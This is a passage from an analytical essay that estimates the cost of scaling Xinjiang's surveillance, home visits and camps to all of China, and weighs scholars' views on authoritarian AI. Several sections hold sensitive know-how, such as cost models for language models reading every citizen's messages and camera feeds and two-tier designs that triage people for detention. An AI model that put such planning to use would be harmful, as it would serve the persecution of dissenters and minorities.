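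The second row is the least certain, because visitors could see that checkpoints had gone but not what police now do instead. Machines did more sorting under zero-COVID than in the other three cases, because a positive test or a visit to a risky area was easy to turn into a rule. They did not do most of the coercion in any of the four cases.

### Multiplying Xinjiang by 58

China had about 1.39 billion people in 2017, 58 times as many as Xinjiang. Xinjiang spent 2,417 yuan per resident on domestic security that year. At that rate, the whole country would have spent 3.4 trillion yuan, about 4 percent of its economic output, instead of the 1.24 trillion it did spend.

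This probably understates the cost, because Xinjiang's police mostly left Han residents alone. Dividing the entire budget by the region's 13 million Turkic Muslims gives about 4,460 yuan each, or 6.2 trillion yuan for all of China. That overstates the cost, because the budget also paid for ordinary policing and courts. The next table applies both methods to the other main figures.

| | Xinjiang | China, if the effort covered all Xinjiang residents equally | China, if it was all for Turkic Muslims |
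|---|---|---|---|
| Security budget, yuan | 58 billion | 3.4 trillion | 6.2 trillion |
| Budget plus armed police and home visitors' time, yuan | 78–88 billion | 4.5–5.1 trillion | 8.3–9.4 trillion |
| Police | 113,000 | 6.6 million | 12 million |
| Officials visiting homes | 1.1 million | 64 million | 118 million |
| Detainees | 1 million | 58 million | 107 million |

Even the lowest budget figure is more than three times what China spent on its armed forces in 2017, by the estimate in China Brief. Some provinces would have had to raise spending far more than others. Guangdong spent 1,065 yuan per person on domestic security in 2017 and would have had to slightly more than double that. Henan spent 376 yuan per person in 2016 and would have needed more than six times as much.

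Street police are one of the cheaper parts of the system. Zenz and Leibold estimated that China had 2.6 million police in 2017, so reaching 6.6 million would have required hiring 4 million more. At the 4,700 yuan a month that Xinjiang paid its assistants, their wages would have cost about 227 billion yuan a year, less than a fifth of what China already spent on domestic security.

Home visits and camps are much harder to extend. The higher estimate for home visitors, 118 million, exceeds the Communist Party's entire membership of about 100 million. The higher estimate for detainees, 107 million, is the better one because nearly all the people in the camps were Turkic Muslims. At the two Konasheher camps' ratio of one officer to 12 detainees, guarding that many people would take 8.9 million officers, more than the lower estimate for the whole police force. If each detainee would otherwise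 have produced an average person's share of output, detaining them for a year would also cost China 7.7 percent of its annual output.

### Why the multiplication could mislead

Some of Xinjiang's 2017 spending was on one-time purchases. Without the extra 13 or 14 billion yuan that went into buildings and equipment, the region would have spent about 1,850 yuan per person, or 2.6 trillion yuan if applied to all of China. The rest of the country already has many of the cameras, face databases and ID systems that Xinjiang had to install. Police stations 500 meters apart would each serve more people in Shanghai than in Kashgar, so a crowded city would need fewer per resident.

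Other differences would make a national system more expensive. Xinjiang received money and police from the rest of China, and the extra spending raised its output partly because taxpayers elsewhere paid for it. A national campaign would have to take the money and workers from other parts of China's own economy.

Wage differences matter little when scaling Xinjiang's security spending to all of China. When Zenz adjusted security budgets for local pay, he put Xinjiang's average wage at 99 percent of the national level, even though the region is poorer than the coast.

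The largest uncertainty is how people would react. Xinjiang's authorities faced a minority with few allies in the party, the army or the courts. A campaign against the whole population would also target the families of the people who run those institutions.

### The price of reading everyone's messages

Observing and sorting are the tasks that AI could make much cheaper. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each of China's 1.4 billion people sends and receives 5,000 tokens of text a day, or a few thousand words, and that a small Chinese model can read a million tokens for $0.10. Reading all of this text for a year would take about 2.6 quadrillion tokens and cost about $256 million, or 18 cents per person, compared with about $375 per person in Xinjiang's 2017 security budget.

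Both inputs are assumptions, and either could be off by a factor of ten or more.

| Tokens per person per day | At $0.10 per million | At $1 per million | At $10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $51 million | $511 million | $5.1 billion |
| 5,000 | $256 million | $2.6 billion | $26 billion |
| 50,000 | $2.6 billion | $26 billion | $256 billion |

Only the highest figure exceeds China's domestic security spending, which was a little over $200 billion in 2022. The police would have no reason to pay the highest price for every message. If a cheap model read everything and a model 100 times as expensive reread the most suspicious 1 percent, the total would only double, to $511 million. Rereading a 100,000-token file on each person every day would cost more, $5.1 billion a year at the lowest price.

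The same models could analyze speech if it were recorded. An hour of talk at 150 words a minute is about 12,000 tokens, so analyzing an hour a day for everyone would add roughly $600 million, plus the cost of turning the sound into text. Home visits in Xinjiang took time worth about 10 billion yuan a year, which scales up to about 1 trillion yuan for 1.39 billion people. Speech analysis might save some of that, but software could not do everything the visitors did, because they also taught, searched and intimidated the families they stayed with.

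Obtaining people's messages may be harder than reading them. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, report interviews with police in a southern Chinese city in 2022. Officers could get phone locations, call records and text messages with approval from the city authorities, but they needed approval from a provincial command center to get WeChat data. Phone location had become their favorite tool because it was convenient and accurate. So in 2022 local police could not freely search everyone's chats, though the party could loosen these rules whenever it liked.

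Analyzing video would cost far more than analyzing text. Urumqi had 160,000 cameras for 3.5 million people, and the same ratio would give China 64 million. If a model processed one picture per second from each camera, at 250 tokens per picture and $0.10 per million tokens, the cost would be about $50 billion a year, or 200 times as much as for the text. But most pictures show an empty street or people walking by. If simpler software passed only one picture in 100 to the model, the cost would fall to about $500 million a year.

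Under the same assumptions, if one AI chip can read 10,000 tokens a second, reading everyone's text would take about 8,000 chips running all year, while watching every camera each second would take 1.6 million. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls chips and the machines that make them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and says China is several years behind in producing the best chips in quantity. Export limits could therefore hold back the training of the strongest models and the constant analysis of video, but they are very unlikely to stop a government from getting the 8,000 chips it would need to read messages.

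### Where the work would pile up

In one week of June 2017, the IJOP flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures with roughly 10 million residents. At that rate, a national platform would flag 3.4 million people a week. If two officers spent half a day on each case, the checks would occupy 680,000 officers full-time, about a quarter of China's police in 2017. Detention would be a larger problem. Officials in southern Xinjiang sent 64 percent of the people flagged that week to camps, and the same share across China would be 2.2 million new detainees a week. At that pace, the camps would hold 107 million people in less than a year.

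June 2017 was close to the height of the campaign, so no government would have to keep up that rate. AI could also take over some of the checking. A model could read a person's messages and travel records before anyone visited, which might explain most flags. If this closed nine cases out of ten, the visits would need only 68,000 officers. But messages contain far more that the authorities could object to than electricity records do. A model that reviewed everyone weekly and wrongly flagged one person in 1,000 each time would produce 1.4 million false alarms a week.

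*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that better technology cannot remove this problem. Any system that estimates risk needs a threshold above which officials act. Officials punish and anger many innocent people if the threshold is low, and miss real opponents if it is high. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between the two, and give the sudden end of zero-COVID as an example. Requiring a person to confirm each alert prevents some mistakes but loses much of the speed that made AI attractive.

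Their claim that no amount of processing power can overcome the rarity of dissent is too strong. If the model wrongly flagged one person in a million instead of one in 1,000, there would be 1,400 false alarms a week nationwide, which the police could easily handle. Their other two reasons are better. People change their behavior once they learn what the software looks for, and local officials distort the data to please their superiors.

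Loyalty is also hard for AI to learn to judge, because the police rarely find out whether someone they suspected was really disloyal. A model trained on the records of Xinjiang's police will learn to predict whom they detained, whether or not those people were disloyal. A model can learn from past cases to recognize people planning a march, since the police can see whether the march happened. AI is therefore likely to become good at detecting organized protest well before it can reliably tell what people believe.

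### A state without loyal staff

Amodei's main fear is that machines could replace the soldiers, police and officials dictators need today, many of whom will refuse to carry out certain orders. Machines would carry out all of them. He describes armed drones numerous enough to follow every citizen, surveillance that could list everyone who disagrees with the government even if they have never said so, and AI companions that reshape a person's opinions over years. He expects the resulting governments to be extremely hard to overthrow because their subjects would have no comparable AI.

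Political writers made part of this argument before language models existed. *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), a post on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, points out that a ruler has to pay a large security force to keep it loyal. A ruler who could automate repression would save that money and have less reason to provide for anyone else.

Iran's experience partly supports this fear. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the country's cameras did not stop millions of people from joining protests in January 2026. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have passed 30,000. A government that has to bring in foreigners to shoot protesters may not fully trust its own forces, and armed machines would remove that worry.

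Xinjiang is weaker evidence for Amodei's argument. Some assistant police came to regret their work, as Baimurat did, but the authorities still found tens of thousands of people to do it, and human conscience did not prevent the camps. Amodei has a commercial interest in this debate, because his company competes with Chinese developers and he wants to stop chip sales to them, but that does not affect the logic of his argument.

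### Informants and party committees

The political scientist Minxin Pei gives people a much larger role. His book *The Sentinel State* uses yearbooks that China's counties publish about their own work. In a 2024 interview with China Leadership Monitor, he calls labor and organization the backbone of the system. He estimates that general informants, most of them unpaid, make up 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. The police recruit more specialized informants separately.

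This network keeps the secret police small. Pei calculates that China would need 8.5 million secret police to have as many per person as East Germany did. Instead, party committees divide the work among police, universities, neighborhood committees and state companies. Foreign governments that buy Chinese cameras don't also get a party with members in every workplace.

The system also concentrates on relatively few people. Pei estimates that the two main watch lists contain 7.3 to 12.7 million people, slightly under 1 percent of the population. The lists include people who repeatedly petition the government, former soldiers and members of ethnic minorities. At politically sensitive times, local authorities may assign five people to watch one important target. Doing this for everyone on the lists would take between 36 and 64 million people. Pei thinks the system could be overwhelmed if an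 economic slump drove another 1 percent of the population to protest.

Language models weaken one part of Pei's argument. Many informants report what people say, and software can now read much of that directly. Anthropic found a single Chinese office using AI for investigations that once took many teams. A watch list twice as long would cost little more to monitor online. But if a target leaves his phone at home and puts on a mask, someone has to find him. Pei acknowledges that outsiders know little about how the high-tech part of the system works, so he may underrate it.

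### Watching everyone but arresting few

Xu Xu, another political scientist, argues that a ruler who knows whom to coerce doesn't need to coerce everyone. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) describes a ruler who cannot tell committed opponents from people with milder complaints, because both hide their views. A large protest needs both groups, so the ruler spends money on schools, welfare and other benefits to keep people with milder complaints from joining. Surveillance lets him identify and arrest the committed opponents, and he can then spend less on everyone else.

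Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a national police computer system that reached different counties at different times. He compared changes in spending and arrests between counties that had completed the system and counties that had not. In counties with the system, security spending and the number of political prisoners rose, while spending on welfare, agriculture and other public goods fell.

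Part of the rise in security spending may be the cost of the new equipment, but that can't explain the additional political prisoners. The police might also have started with the counties they were most worried about. Xu got similar results after accounting for earlier trends and comparing similar counties, which makes it less likely that the choice of counties explains the results but doesn't rule it out.

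In "The totalitarian threat," his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan thinks that better surveillance would make dissent easier to find but would probably not make a totalitarian government last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. In Caplan's view, the danger to such governments came from their own leaders. Mikhail Gorbachev rose through the Soviet party and then began the reforms that brought the system down, and Deng Xiaoping similarly moved China away from Maoism.

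Caplan argues that contact with freer and richer countries helped turn such officials into skeptics. He therefore worries most about a totalitarian world government, which would have no outside world for comparison. In a 2008 Econlib post, he repeated his estimate of a 5 percent chance that one will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. By the same reasoning, near-total control in China alone would be less stable, because its elite would still see how people live elsewhere.

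### Would better sorting mean fewer camps?

If the aim is to prevent organized opposition, accurate sorting could greatly reduce the need for camps. If police detained one person in 10,000 instead of one in 13, China would have 139,000 such detainees, and guarding them at Konasheher's ratio would take about 11,600 officers instead of 8.9 million. Caplan's Soviet example suggests that even fewer detentions could be enough.

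But Xu's results suggest that better information can also increase repression. In the counties he studied, police had been leaving opponents alone because they could not identify them, and the new system let them make more arrests. They had not been holding many people whom they could release once they knew more.

Sorting people would help even less if the government wanted to change how they live, as it did in Xinjiang. More accurate software there would have found more people who prayed. Trying to change the beliefs or family lives of 1.39 billion people would need large-scale coercion, however well the state could sort them.

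Surveillance alone also seems to lose some of its effect over time. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) argues that surveillance makes people in China follow everyday rules more closely because they watch themselves and one another, but that this effect fades as they get used to it and learn what they can get away with. If so, the government would have to keep punishing people, and paying to do so, for surveillance to remain effective.

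### Robots and locked accounts

The price of a capable police robot would probably not be an obstacle. Keeping one guard at a post around the clock takes just over four people working 40-hour weeks. If they were paid the same as Xinjiang's assistants, they would cost about 237,000 yuan a year. A robot that could do the whole job for five years would save money if it cost less than about 1.2 million yuan, ignoring repairs and electricity.

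No such robot seems to be at work in Chinese policing. Detention is especially hard to automate because it involves many different tasks. Guards have to take someone out of a home without killing him, move him in a vehicle, feed him, get him to a doctor and stop him from hurting others. Killing takes much less skill, so armed drones could help a government put down an uprising long before robots could run a camp. Amodei's warning is most convincing on this point.

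Computers can already carry out some milder forms of coercion, as with the red health codes in Zhengzhou, though guards had to enforce those. A government could also block someone's train tickets, bank account or phone without sending anyone. These measures cost almost nothing per person and might stop most people from attending a protest. They work less well on people who have little to lose, and police may eventually need to arrest someone who can't travel or pay for food.

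### The Han majority

Chen and Zhan's survey experiments give some idea of what most Chinese people would accept. In March and April 2023 they questioned more than 2,000 internet users about public cameras, cameras in housing compounds, phone location tracking and monitoring of phone activity. Everyone read about the benefits of surveillance, and some also read that the state uses it to monitor the population, to repress dissidents, or both.

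Most respondents accepted both kinds of camera, but support fell sharply for phone monitoring. Support was lower still among people who had read about the state's political aims, especially for the more intrusive measures. Reading everyone's messages, which is the cheapest form of mass surveillance, is therefore among the least popular. The respondents were mostly under 40 and answered only months after zero-COVID ended, so they may have been unusually wary of phone tracking. Some may also have been afraid to criticize the government, in which case real support is even lower.

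People can dislike surveillance without resisting it, and police can read messages secretly, but mass detention would be impossible to hide. If the authorities detained one person in 13 at random, about 80 percent of police officers would have at least one detainee among their 20 closest relatives and friends. In practice, detentions would cluster in certain families and places, so the share would be lower, but the state would still be asking millions of officers to guard people like their own parents. In Xinjiang, by contrast, the campaign usually did not threaten Han officials' families.

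A government might get around this by targeting one group at a time, such as members of a banned religion or unemployed migrants, while assuring everyone else they are safe. Zero-COVID suggests that most people will put up with harsh controls if they think the purpose is good and expect them to end. It gives little reason to think they would accept permanent controls with no such purpose.

### What the leaders want

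There is no good evidence that China's leaders plan to extend the camps or the home visits to the Han population. Domestic security took about the same share of government spending in 2022 as in 2012. The party has been expanding its community workforce and police software, which fits a policy of watching everyone and coercing a small minority. It has reserved its harshest measures for groups whose loyalty to China it doubts.

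High costs would not necessarily stop a leadership that wanted more control. Caplan points out that Stalin and Mao were most secure when their policies were starving millions. Their systems softened because later leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain them. A future Chinese leader could decide that control was worth 4 or even 10 percent of output. AI makes the first steps easier, since he could begin with cheap monitoring and put off the decision about camps.

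Pei and Caplan agree that ordinary citizens are not the main danger to such a leader. Pei says only insiders pose a plausible threat to Xi's rule. Caplan wrote in 2008 that surveillance would not expose secret skeptics in the party, but he was thinking of something like the two-way television sets in George Orwell's *1984*. He thought brain scans might one day expose them. A language model that compared an official's writing over many years might come closer to exposing them than a camera does, although people who have risen through the party are practiced at writing what their superiors want to read.

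Reading the messages of 100 million party members would cost about $18 million a year on the same assumptions as before. Acting on the results would take far fewer people than it did in Xinjiang, because the party can end an official's career without sending him to a camp.
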